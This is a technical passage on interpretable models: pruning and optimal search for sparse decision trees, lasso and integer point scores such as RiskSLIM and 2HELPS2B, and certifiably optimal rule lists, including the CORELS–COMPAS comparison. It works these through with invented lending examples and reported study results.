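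$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha \times (\text{number of leaves in } T)$$

Here $R(T)$ is the share of training cases that tree $T$ gets wrong, and $\alpha$ is the penalty added for each leaf. Lower scores are better. Collapsing a subtree means replacing it with a single leaf, which raises the error but reduces the number of leaves.

For example, a lender with 1,000 training loans has grown a large tree, and one of its subtrees has five leaves and makes 20 errors. Collapsed into one leaf, it would make 32. The collapse costs 12 errors, or 0.012 of all loans, and saves four leaves. It pays off once $\alpha$ exceeds

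$$\frac{0.032 - 0.020}{5 - 1} = 0.003.$$

A subtree's threshold may change as pruning proceeds. If one test inside the subtree corrects only a single loan, that test has a threshold of 0.001, so the algorithm removes it first. The subtree then has four leaves and 21 errors, and its threshold rises to $(0.032 - 0.021)/3 \approx 0.0037$. The algorithm therefore collapses the subtree with the lowest threshold, recalculates the others and repeats until only the root is left. This produces a series of ever smaller trees, each the best pruned version for some range of $\alpha$.

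For the original loan tree, with its 800 training loans, the series is short:

| Price per leaf ($\alpha$) | Tests that remain | Leaves | Training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0125 | Late payments, income, debt | 4 | 110 |
| 0.0125 to 0.025 | Late payments, income | 3 | 120 |
| Above 0.025 | None | 1 | 160 |

No value of $\alpha$ gives a tree with two leaves, because the late-payments test does not help without the income test. Pruning may therefore not produce a tree with the number of leaves a lender wants.

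People normally choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation. The software divides the training loans into, say, five parts, trains on four, measures accuracy on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the one left out. The lender picks the $\alpha$ with the best average accuracy and still has the 200 held-out loans for a final test.

### A pattern that greedy training misses

Pruning can only remove tests from the tree that CART grew. If CART started with the wrong test, every pruned version starts with it too.

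The classic case is exclusive-or, a pattern in which the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Imagine 400 loans to farmers and shopkeepers, some of whom have seasonal incomes and some of whom have seasonal repayment schedules. Borrowers default if the two do not match. There are 100 loans of each kind:

| | Seasonal schedule | Regular schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal income | All repaid | All defaulted |
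| Regular income | All defaulted | All repaid |

Half of the borrowers with seasonal incomes defaulted, and so did half of those with regular incomes, so a test on income leaves the impurity at 0.5. A test on the schedule does no better. A useless feature, such as whether the borrower applied on a Monday, can lower the impurity by chance. If 44 of the 80 Monday applicants happened to default, testing for Mondays lowers the average impurity to 0.49875, so CART chooses that test. With a depth limit of two, each branch then has room for only one more test, which cannot detect a mismatch between income and schedule, so the finished tree classifies little more than half of the loans correctly.

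A tree of depth two that tests income at the root and the schedule on both branches gets all 400 right with four leaves. A method has to evaluate the income test by the tests that can follow it to find this tree.

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) proved in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that, for any depth limit, there are data on which greedy training stays near 50% accuracy while a method with some lookahead comes as close to 100% as desired. Real data are rarely this difficult for greedy training.

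### Searching for the best small tree

An optimal tree achieves the best value of the training objective among all the trees that the limit allows. Two of the best-known methods, OSDT (optimal sparse decision trees, 2019) and its successor GOSDT (2020), minimise the share of misclassified examples plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf. Cost-complexity pruning uses the same formula but considers only the pruned versions of a single tree, while these methods search over every possible tree.

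With $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1,000 loans, an extra leaf lowers the score only if it corrects more than ten predictions. The penalty also limits the tree's total size. If 200 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, a single leaf that predicts repayment for everyone scores $0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21$. A tree with 21 or more leaves scores at least 0.21 even if it makes no errors, so it cannot do better than the single leaf.

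It is easy to set the penalty too high. Van der Linden and colleagues criticise the practice of using $\lambda = 1/n$ to get a tree with at most $n$ leaves. For a ten-leaf limit, that means a penalty of 0.1 per leaf. A perfect tree with ten leaves would score 1.0 (lower is better), while a single leaf never scores worse than 0.6 when there are two possible outcomes, so training would never select the ten-leaf tree.

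The software uses branch and bound to search all the trees without building each one. It works out the best score that any tree in a family could achieve, and discards the whole family if that score is not good enough. Suppose the search has found a four-leaf tree with 120 errors in 1,000 loans, which scores 0.16. It can then discard all trees with 16 or more leaves, because the leaves alone add at least 0.16. Next it tries starting with a test on the length of the loan, and finds that the best possible subtree for short loans has two leaves and 135 errors, a score of 0.155. The long loans need at least one leaf, which adds 0.01 and brings the total to at least 0.165. The search can therefore drop every tree that starts with this test without examining the long loans.

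*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) applies the same reasoning lower in the tree by limiting the objective value of each branch. The limit is the maximum allowed for the whole subtree, minus the lowest value achievable for the other branch, minus $\lambda$ for the test that separates them. The search discards any candidate for a branch that exceeds its limit.

Two properties of trees further reduce the search. Testing late payments and then income isolates the same loans as testing income and then late payments, so the software can solve that group once and reuse the answer. Neighbouring cut-offs also give similar results. If moving an income cut-off transfers 30 loans from one branch to the other, the lowest achievable number of errors falls by at most 30. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses a bound of this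 kind to rule out all the cut-offs around a bad one.

Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding optimal trees is NP-hard, so no method can be fast on every data set if, as computer scientists widely conjecture, P differs from NP. Bounds work well when some trees are clearly better than others, but they aren't guaranteed to discard enough trees. Babbar and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the number of subproblems grows as $(2k)^d$ for $k$ yes-no features and a depth of $d$. With 100 features and a depth of five, that is 320 billion.

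Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn against reading too much into NP-hardness, since modern solvers routinely handle large instances of hard problems. Van der Linden and colleagues' timings support this for small trees. Their software found optimal trees of depth four for 100,000 cases and 250 yes-no features within minutes, but needed more than two hours with 300 features. A numerical feature such as income counts as several of these, because the software first converts it into one yes-no feature for each cut-off it will consider.

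A search can also optimise for goals that have no good greedy measure. Nemecek and colleagues used a general-purpose solver to maximise the accuracy of a tree's least accurate leaf. At a depth of four, their trees beat CART's leaf accuracy by an average of seven percentage points. Their overall accuracy was lower on at least some data, including a set of criminal records on which their tree was right less than 65% of the time and CART's nearly 67%. The solver failed to prove that its trees were the best possible, even after eight hours on eight processor cores.

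### How much better optimal trees are

Researchers disagreed for years about whether optimal trees predict better than CART trees. Van der Linden and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to the depth limit. Optimal trees tended to do better in studies that gave both methods the same limit, but CART often did better in studies that let its trees grow freely.

They then ran the largest comparison so far, on 109 real data sets with two possible outcomes and between 250 and 100,000 cases each. They gave both methods the same yes-no features and tuned the size of both kinds of tree by cross-validation. Under the same depth limit, the optimal trees were on average 1.3 percentage points more accurate than CART's on new data at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. CART without a depth limit was very slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees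 were five times as large.

The second result is more useful to a lender who wants to read the model, because optimal training reaches roughly the same accuracy with a tree a fifth of the size. Under a fixed depth limit, more data did not bring CART up to the accuracy of optimal training. On data generated from trees of depth three, CART limited to depth three levelled off at 98% accuracy, and even a limit of four was not enough for it to recover the original tree.

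The benefit goes mainly to the auditor. An earlier version of the study also measured the average number of tests per case on the generated data. CART's trees used about as many as the optimal trees unless more than 30% of the labels were wrong, so most applicants would hardly notice which method the lender had used.

Critics had also suspected that optimal trees would overfit, since a thorough search has more chances to find accidental patterns. They did overfit on small data sets when the researchers fixed the tree size without tuning it. With tuning, the optimal trees were more accurate than CART's under the same limit, and on generated data they were at least as robust to added noise.

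### Faster searches

Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices harm a tree most near its root. Near the leaves, where few tests remain, the greedy choice is usually close to the best one. Their method, SPLIT, therefore searches the top levels of the tree thoroughly, on the assumption that greedy training will complete the rest, and then replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. On a data set about bicycle rentals, SPLIT took about ten seconds and GOSDT about a thousand, with very similar results. A variant that looks only one level ahead at each step took about one second.

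One level of lookahead is enough for the seasonal loans. When the search tries income as the first test, greedy training picks the schedule test on both branches, and the total error drops to zero.

*Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti, 2026) presents TREVIS, a method that uses neural networks to search for a small tree. TREVIS generates 20,000 random trees for a data set and trains one network to convert each tree into a list of 60 numbers and back. A second network learns to predict a tree's score from those numbers. The score is a measure of the tree's accuracy minus a penalty for each leaf. TREVIS then starts from 50,000 random lists, adjusts each one to raise its predicted score, converts the 500 most promising back into trees and keeps the best. The networks are used only to find the tree, so the lender still gets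 a model it can read.

Fidone and colleagues tested it on 18 data sets, using the weighted F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that takes both missed cases and false alarms into account for each outcome. The averages for trees trained on yes-no features were:

| Method | F1-score | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| TREVIS | 0.841 | 8.9 |
| GOSDT | 0.841 | 11.1 |
| CART | 0.832 | 11.9 |
| DL8.5 | 0.851 | 19.4 |

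DL8.5 is another optimal-tree method, but it limits depth and does not penalize leaves, which probably explains its larger trees. TREVIS could match GOSDT with fewer leaves because GOSDT's guarantee of finding the best tree covers only the score on the training data for a given penalty, and GOSDT ran out of time on two data sets. TREVIS gives no guarantee. It also did worse than CART when it had to choose among all the original numerical cut-offs, scoring 0.807 against 0.832, although its trees had half as many leaves. TREVIS took about eight minutes to train on average, compared with a small fraction of a second for CART.

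For a lender whose data has three features, an exact search is the obvious choice because it would finish almost at once and prove that its tree is optimal. The faster methods become worthwhile with hundreds of yes-no features or deeper trees.

### When a tuned tree is still unreadable

Tuning $\alpha$ by cross-validation doesn't necessarily keep a tree small, because it selects the tree that predicts best. If a tree with 120 leaves predicts slightly better than one with 12, cross-validation will choose the larger tree. This happened in van der Linden and colleagues' comparison, where CART's trees were five times the size of the optimal ones after careful tuning.

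The problem is easy to spot by counting the leaves and comparing the number with the limit that the lender set for its readers. It also helps to look at the accuracy of the whole series of pruned trees. The lender might see this:

| Leaves | Cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 120 | 86.1% |
| 12 | 85.6% |
| 4 | 85.0% |

With 800 loans, an accuracy of about 86% has a standard error of roughly 1.2 percentage points, so the improvement from the extra 116 leaves could easily be due to chance. A common rule, which goes back to CART's inventors, is to choose the smallest tree whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best. Here, that tree has four leaves.

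The rule does not always produce a readable tree. With a million loans, the standard error is tiny, so the rule can keep splits that add very little accuracy. It is safer to impose the readers' limit as a hard cap first, then tune $\alpha$ only among trees that satisfy it. An optimal search under the same cap will show whether a better small tree exists. If the best one is still not accurate enough, no setting of $\alpha$ can give the lender a tree that is both small enough and accurate enough.

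Before rejecting a tree that is slightly too large, the lender can check whether a smaller one makes exactly the same predictions. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) describes how to find the smallest such tree by building an artificial data set from the original tree's leaves and running a modified optimal-tree search on it. This search is also NP-hard, but manageable for small trees. It can shrink a tree that is badly arranged, but not one with 120 distinctions that all matter.

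### When small changes in the data give a different tree

A trivial difference in the data can also lead greedy training to produce a completely different tree. In the loan example, training chose the late-payments test for the root because it had the lowest average impurity, 0.2600. Suppose the second-best test was for incomes below 28,000 dollars, which separated 160 loans with 87 defaults from 640 loans with 73 defaults, for an average impurity of 0.2609.

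The lender then discovers that one borrower with an income below 28,000 dollars and a single late payment, recorded as having repaid, in fact defaulted. Correcting this record raises the average to 0.2620 for late payments and lowers it to 0.2607 for income. CART now puts income at the root, so it chooses all the later tests for different groups of loans, and the new diagram may look nothing like the old one.

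An optimal search does not fix this, because the best tree may be only marginally better than many others. Vidal and Ferry point out that real prediction tasks rarely have a single best model. On a data set of applications for home-equity credit, a fast version of the search by Babbar and colleagues returned 542 trees, and 528 of them had an objective within 0.01 of the best. A small change in the data could make any of several trees the best.

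The lender can detect instability by training the tree again on, say, 100 random samples of its loans and recording how often the root test changes and how many applicants get a different prediction. If the trees change but the predictions hardly do, the lender can mostly rely on the decisions but not on the reasons read from the tree. A refused applicant might hear this month that her late payments counted against her and next month that her income did. If the predictions change as well, some applicants are being refused because of which loans happened to be in the sample.

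More data helps stabilize a tree, at least a shallow one. Van der Linden and colleagues found that CART's choices under a depth limit eventually stopped changing as they added cases. A larger minimum leaf size also helps by removing tests that depend on only a few borrowers. A random forest would make the predictions even more stable, but nobody could follow how it reached them.

When several trees perform almost equally well, loan officers could look at a dozen of them and pick one with tests they find sensible and features that are hard to misreport. The lender should then keep that tree until new data show that it has become clearly worse than the alternatives, instead of retraining every month and accepting whichever tree scores best.

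## Limiting linear models, point scores and rules

A lender who finds trees too unstable or too repetitive can limit the size of other kinds of model. A linear model gets shorter when training sets a weight to zero, and a rule-based model gets shorter when training drops a rule or a condition. The training objective can include a penalty for each nonzero weight, rule or condition, as tree methods penalize each leaf.

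### How a penalty removes features

Suppose the lender trains a linear model of default risk and gets weights of 0.9 for late payments, −0.4 for income and 0.15 for the length of the loan. The three features are uncorrelated and the lender has rescaled them to vary equally, so training can set each weight independently of the others.

The L1 penalty, better known as the lasso, adds a charge in proportion to the absolute size of each weight. If $r$ is the raw weight and the charge is 0.2 per unit, the new weight $w$ is the one that minimises

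$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - r)^2 + 0.2\,|w|.$$

The squared term measures the error from moving a weight away from its raw value. Lowering the late-payments weight slightly from 0.9 adds hardly any error and reduces the penalty by 0.2 per unit. The error grows faster the further the weight moves, and below 0.7 it would grow faster than the penalty falls. Income moves from −0.4 to −0.2 for the same reason. Loan length ends at zero because raising its weight from zero would reduce the error by at most 0.15 per unit, less than the 0.2 penalty.

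A penalty on the count of non-zero weights adds the same amount for each one, whatever its size. Removing a weight increases the error by $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$, which is 0.405 for late payments, 0.08 for income and about 0.011 for loan length. A penalty of 0.02 per weight again puts the cut-off at 0.2, since $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$. This removes loan length but leaves the other two weights unchanged, because shrinking them would not reduce the penalty.

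| Feature | Raw weight | L1 penalty | Count penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Income | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Loan length | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Both penalties select the same features, but the L1 penalty distorts their relative weights. Late payments had 2.25 times the weight of income in the raw model and have 3.5 times its weight under the L1 penalty. A common remedy is to use the L1 penalty only to choose the features, then retrain the model on those features without it.

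The L1 penalty is popular for computational reasons. When features are correlated, the best value of one weight depends on all the others, so training can't treat them separately. The error plus the L1 penalty is still convex, meaning that its graph is bowl-shaped and any downhill path leads to the lowest value. With the count penalty, the sum is not convex. The penalty rises by its full amount as soon as a weight leaves zero, so the slope can't be used to tell which features are worth including.

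Finding the best subset of features can, in the worst case, require comparing every subset, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Adding features one at a time can miss the best subset. For example, if loan default depends on the gap between a household's income and its spending, and the two rise together, either one may be nearly useless alone even though both together predict default very well.

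Choosing the best subset of features is NP-hard, like finding the best tree, but Vidal and Ferry report large advances. In 2016 Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used a general-purpose solver to find provably best linear models with hundreds to a few thousand candidate features, and a 2026 method for graphics processors handles up to 100,000. An exact search also lets the lender set a limit of five features directly, whereas with the L1 penalty the lender has to try different penalty strengths until five features are left.

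### Point scores

Even a two-feature model is awkward to use by hand if the weights are 0.7 and −0.2. A point score replaces them with small whole numbers. Doctors use one called CHADS2 to estimate the risk of a stroke. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of zero means a risk of 1.9%, and the maximum of six means 18.2%.

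A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS2. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes this as one of the usual ways to make such a score, along with rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression. Rounding can discard important information. If three warning signs each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero, although together they more than triple the odds of default.

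Ustun and Rudin's alternative is to require whole numbers during training. Their objective is

$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}_i(w) + C \times (\text{number of features with non-zero points}),$$

where every entry of $w$ must come from a short list such as −5, −4, …, 5. The two main versions differ in the loss. SLIM (supersparse linear integer model) uses the 0-1 loss, which counts wrong predictions, and suits a lender who only wants to approve or refuse. It also includes a tiny charge on the size of the points to break ties, so that it returns 1, 1 and 2 instead of the equivalent 2, 2 and 4.

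RiskSLIM, the version for estimating risk, uses the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A predicted risk of 73% incurs a loss of 0.31 if the borrower defaults and 1.31 if she repays, so training favors probabilities that match the real frequencies.

An invented score for the lender might look like this:

| Condition | Points |
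|---|---|
| Two or more late payments | 2 |
| Income below 30,000 dollars | 2 |
| Debt ratio above 40% | 3 |

| Total | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of default | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The risks come from the logistic formula, $1/(1 + e^{3 - \text{total}})$, where training would also set the constant 3. The applicant from the first section has three late payments, earns 26,000 dollars and has a debt ratio of 25%. She gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points and a predicted risk of 73%. With an income of 30,000 dollars, she would get 2 points and a risk of 27%.

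The loan tree never used her debt ratio, but the score always does, and a ratio above 40% would raise her predicted risk of default to 98%. Every applicant therefore has to check all three lines of the score, but an auditor has only those same three lines to read. Because points can only add up, no point score can represent the seasonal loans from the previous section, where borrowers default if exactly one of two conditions holds. If either condition alone adds enough points to predict default, both together add even more.

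Whole-number training can also enforce requirements that a lender would otherwise have to impose by hand. Ustun and Rudin's examples include using between five and ten features, allowing at most three age cut-offs, and using one feature only if another is present. Because the method can prove that its score is optimal, a lender who gets a poor result can tell whether the requirements caused it, whereas with a rounded model the rounding might be the cause.

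The search is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. RiskSLIM handles the curved logistic loss with cutting planes, which are flat surfaces that touch the loss at one point and lie below it everywhere else. The basic procedure repeats these steps:

1. Find the whole-number points that minimise the flat approximation plus the penalty. No score can do better than this value, so it is a lower bound.
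2. Calculate the true loss for those points and remember the best score so far.
3. Add a new flat surface at those points and repeat until the lower bound meets the best score.

Each round makes the integer program harder to solve. On an artificial problem with 50,000 cases and 20 features, the basic procedure stalled at round 86 and still had a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's improved version adds the surfaces during a single branch-and-bound search, so it never has to solve a whole integer program to add one. It found a score within 10% of the optimum after nine minutes and the optimal score after just under four hours. Both versions read the data only to calculate new surfaces, so the time they spend on it grows in proportion to the number of cases.

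### A point score in hospitals

Doctors have used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates whether a hospital patient will have a seizure while an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity. Many such seizures have no visible signs, and long recordings are expensive. The score gives one point for an earlier seizure, one point for each of four EEG patterns and two points for a fifth pattern, brief potentially ictal rhythmic discharges.

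The developers trained it on 5,427 recordings. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, then checked it against the records of 2,111 other patients at six medical centres:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of a seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Share of new patients with a seizure | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

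The average calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual risk, was 4.0%, compared with 2.7% in the original data. Most predictions were slightly too low. The AUC (area under the curve) was 0.804, so a randomly chosen patient with a seizure would rank above one without a seizure about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The score also worked when Struck and colleagues calculated it from only the first hour of recording. Among patients who scored zero and had not yet had a seizure, about 3% had one within the next 72 hours. The researchers concluded that one hour of recording is enough for those patients and recommended 12 hours for a score of one and at least 24 for higher scores.

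Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, tested that advice at three hospital campuses in Texas by adding the score and the recommended duration to EEG reports. They report that average monitoring time for patients with scores of two or less fell by 22.5%. All their monthly figures average about 27 hours before the change and 22.6 after, a smaller fall of about 17%. The study had no control group and covered only two months before the change and four after.

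Valaparla and colleagues excluded patients with seizures from the comparison, which by itself would make shorter monitoring look safe. The 18 excluded after the change had all scored above two in the first hour, so the score had not missed them, but shorter recordings could still have missed silent seizures in other patients. Doctors also followed the score loosely, despite its simplicity. The advice for patients who scored zero was one hour of monitoring, but they still averaged 16.4 hours, down from 22.4.

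### Rule sets and rule lists

A lender whose policy depends on combinations of conditions may prefer rules. A rule set predicts default if at least one of its rules matches, and their order doesn't matter. The policy from the second section is a rule set, with one rule for late payments and low income and another for high debt and long loans. An applicant can understand a refusal from one matching rule but has to check every rule to understand an approval.

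In a rule list, the first matching rule decides, so an exception can be stated once, before the rules it overrides. For example, a list could first predict repayment for anyone whose savings exceed a year's repayments, and only then consider late payments and debt. A rule set would have to add "and has no such savings" to every rule.

Either kind is hard to train because there are so many possible rules. A rule can require each feature to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so 20 yes-no features allow about 3.5 billion combinations. Vidal and Ferry describe column generation, a way around this problem for rule sets. The software starts with a few rules, chooses the best set from them under a limit on total complexity, then solves a smaller problem to find a new rule that would improve the set. Some of these methods simplify the arithmetic by counting a repaid loan that matches three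 rules as three errors instead of one, so the set they find is optimal only by that modified count.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, a method that can prove a rule list optimal. CORELS draws its rules from a fixed set of candidate conditions and minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. The paper's main experiment used about 122 candidates, enough for 211 million different lists of four rules.

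CORELS avoids examining most possible rule lists by using branch and bound, as the optimal-tree methods do. It builds each list from the top, and later rules apply only to the cases that earlier rules leave, so adding rules cannot correct earlier mistakes. Suppose the lender has 1,000 loans, the penalty is 0.01 per rule and the best list so far scores 0.150. Another list starts with two rules that misclassify 125 loans. Those errors and the penalty for two rules add up to 0.145, and any further rule brings the total to at least 0.155. CORELS can therefore discard every longer list that starts with these two rules.

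Other shortcuts remove still more lists:

- A rule that decides fewer than 1% of the loans cannot earn back a penalty of 0.01.
- If two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, and so leave over the same loans, CORELS needs to continue only with the more accurate one.
- If two borrowers have identical features and different outcomes, every list must get one of them wrong, which raises the lowest score that any list can reach.

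Once CORELS has examined or discarded every list, the best one it has found is provably optimal. Angelino and colleagues report that it usually found that list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data and the candidate conditions, so a better list might exist that uses, for example, an age cut-off not among those conditions. Vidal and Ferry note that CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but not many features, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of features.

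### The comparison with COMPAS

CORELS became well known for a list that predicts whether a defendant will face a new criminal charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues trained it on records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had collected for an investigation of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used by American courts. The typical list was:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
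- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The researchers divided 6,907 people into ten groups and, for each group, tested a list trained on the other nine. Seven of the ten lists were essentially the one above, and the other three had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25. The ten lists were 66.5% accurate on average. COMPAS, which scores people from 1 to 10, was 66.0% accurate on the same people when a score of 5 or more counted as predicting a new charge. The difference is much smaller than the variation between groups, so the two were about equally accurate. Neither was very good, since predicting no new charge for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

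Angelino and colleagues concluded that the value of COMPAS was unclear. They also objected to its questionnaire of more than 130 items, including whether a parent ever went to jail. They argued that more questions mean more chances for error, and noted that in serious cases courts had miscalculated even a public score with only nine factors. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, rejected a similar criticism in 2018, saying that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the questions are used to identify what help a person needs.

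The comparison favours the list in two ways. CORELS was trained on people from the same county and years as those in the test, while a commercial product has to work in many places. Reducing COMPAS to a yes-or-no prediction also discards the difference between a score of 5 and a score of 10, which a judge might care about. These objections weaken the case against COMPAS in other places, but a county with its own records could train its own list just as easily.

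The dispute over race is harder to settle. ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants. The company replied in 2016 that black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both statements can be true when the two groups have different overall rates of reoffending. Angelino and colleagues found almost the same pattern of errors in their lists, although no optimal list used race even when the software could choose it. They suggested age and criminal history as a likely explanation, since black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more past crimes on average (4.4 compared with 2.6).

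They claimed that fairness is easier to debate when people can read the model, but not that their lists were fair. Some objections are obvious from the list. It predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. It makes the same prediction for a 70-year-old whose four offences date from his youth as for a 25-year-old with four recent ones. The researchers also warned that the lists are unsuitable for setting policy, because they do not describe causes or account for the consequences of different errors.

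### Newer rule learners

Recent methods use neural networks or other large-scale training to find rules, then write the result as a short formula. *TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) trains a network in which each unit may use only a few yes-no inputs. A unit adds up weights for its inputs and switches on if the total is above zero. Because each unit has few inputs, the software can list every input combination in a truth table and look for the shortest rule that gives the same answers.

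For the lender, a unit might have weights of 1 for late payments, 1 for low income and 2 for high debt, and a constant of −1.5. It switches on in five of the eight possible combinations, and the shortest description of those five is "high debt, or late payments and low income". The final model is a weighted sum of such rules and some single features.

If a combination of inputs never occurred in the training data, the software may give it whichever answer makes the rule's formula shorter. This roughly halves the length of rules with five or six inputs, but the printed formula may then disagree with the trained network about an unusual applicant. The lender should use the printed formula to make decisions, so that applicants and auditors are reading the model that the lender uses.

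Soegeng and colleagues, whose company sells TT-Sparse, tested it on 28 data sets and measured a model's complexity by its total number of conditions rather than its number of rules. On ProPublica's data, TT-Sparse had an AUC of 0.730 with nine conditions, and TabM, a black-box neural network, had 0.731. This supports the view that the records contain little that a complex model could use to predict better. On a heart-disease data set, TT-Sparse had a slightly higher AUC than TabM (0.931 against 0.924) with about 11 conditions.

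The formulas were longer on other data sets. On data about electricity prices, TT-Sparse used about 99 conditions and scored 0.882, compared with 0.967 for TabM. Soegeng and colleagues treat 50 conditions as the most that people can understand, and the models they report exceed that limit on ten of the 14 data sets with two outcomes. TT-Sparse had the best average rank of the nine rule and tree methods on those data sets, but its most accurate models are often longer than its inventors consider understandable.

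*Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shorten models by using conditions that can compare a weighted sum of several features with a cut-off, rather than just one feature. In a test on a standard data set of iris flowers, models had to tell one species from the others and at least halve the average loss of a model with no features. The new method needed one rule, while ordinary rule boosting (adding rules one at a time to correct the remaining errors) needed four.

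On census data, reducing the loss by a quarter took a complexity of 7 instead of 28, where complexity counts the rules, the conditions and the features in each condition. No method tested could halve the loss on those data with a complexity of 100 or less. The advantage varied across the 14 data sets, and on several of them ordinary rules were just as short or shorter. Behzadimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that their complexity measure ignores the extra mental arithmetic, which people would notice at once.

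### When the weights mislead

A short model can be easy to calculate and still give its readers false ideas. Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, in which the weight on vaccination changes sign when other features enter, is easy to reproduce with invented numbers for 1,000 people:

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people who caught flu | 60 of 300 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
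| Younger people who caught flu | 2 of 100 (2%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Everyone who caught flu | 62 of 400 (15.5%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both younger and older people. But older people are more likely to catch flu and to have been vaccinated, so vaccinated people have the higher rate overall. A model that uses only vaccination therefore gives it a positive weight, which becomes negative if the model also includes age.

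Neither model is wrong as a predictor. If all you know about someone is that she is vaccinated, a higher estimate is correct, because she is probably older. The mistake is to read the weight as advice and avoid the vaccine. The lender's model could mislead in the same way if the lender sends struggling borrowers to a debt adviser, because seeing the adviser might help them and still earn points towards a refusal.

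Limiting the number of features can cause this problem by removing the feature that explains the others. In the flu example, a limit of one feature would do no harm, because training would keep age, which predicts flu far better than vaccination does. The greater danger is a feature that the lender never recorded or may not legally use. Requiring a negative weight on vaccination would not help, because without age in the data, training would set that weight to zero.

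Readers can misread zero weights in a similar way. If the records contain both monthly pay and yearly income, a sparse model will probably keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample could reverse the choice. An applicant who reads that monthly pay earns no points might conclude that her pay is irrelevant, even though the model counts it through yearly income.

### When the features are unreadable

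A penalty on features, like a limit on a decision tree's leaves, treats an obscure feature such as "component 7" the same as a clear one. A feature can also be obscure to outsiders but clear to the model's users. Most patients wouldn't know what "brief potentially ictal rhythmic discharges" means, but the neurologists who use 2HELPS2B recognise the pattern on an EEG.

Combining features can make a model easier or harder to understand. In a model of diabetes risk, Behzadimanesh and colleagues' software found a condition on the ratio of weight to height that works like body-mass index, which doctors already know. In a two-rule model of Californian house prices, one rule depended on the condition 0.52 × median income + 0.01 × house age + 0.27 × average number of bedrooms − latitude − 0.98 × longitude ≥ 84.02. A person can check this condition with a calculator but would struggle to explain what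 it describes.

The lender can prevent much of this by having loan officers approve the features and cut-offs before training starts. If the software is allowed to build new features, the complexity limit should count every original feature inside them, so that a sum of five inputs counts as five features instead of one.

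## Restricting a model to a sum of one-variable curves

The lender's point score treats two late payments and six late payments alike, because it has a single cut-off. A generalised additive model replaces each line of the score with a curve, so the contribution can change with every value of the feature. The model has the form

$$\text{prediction} = \text{link}\big(\beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)\big).$$

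Here $x_1$ to $x_p$ are the features, each $f_j$ is a curve that turns one feature into a contribution, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The link function converts the total into the final output. For the risk of default, it is the logistic formula $1/(1 + e^{-\text{total}})$. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

An invented model for the lender might have a constant of −1.4 and these three curves:

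- Late payments: −0.5 for none, −0.1 for one, 0.8 for two, 1.2 for three, 1.6 for four, and 1.2 for five or more.
- Income: 0.9 below 20,000 dollars, 0.6 from there to 30,000, 0.1 from 30,000 to 50,000, and −0.4 above that.
- Debt ratio: −0.2 up to 40%, and 1.4 above 40%.

The applicant from the first section has three late payments, an income of 26,000 dollars and a debt ratio of 25%. Her total is −1.4 + 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2, which gives a predicted risk of 55%. With an income of 30,000 dollars, her total would be −0.3 and her risk 43%.

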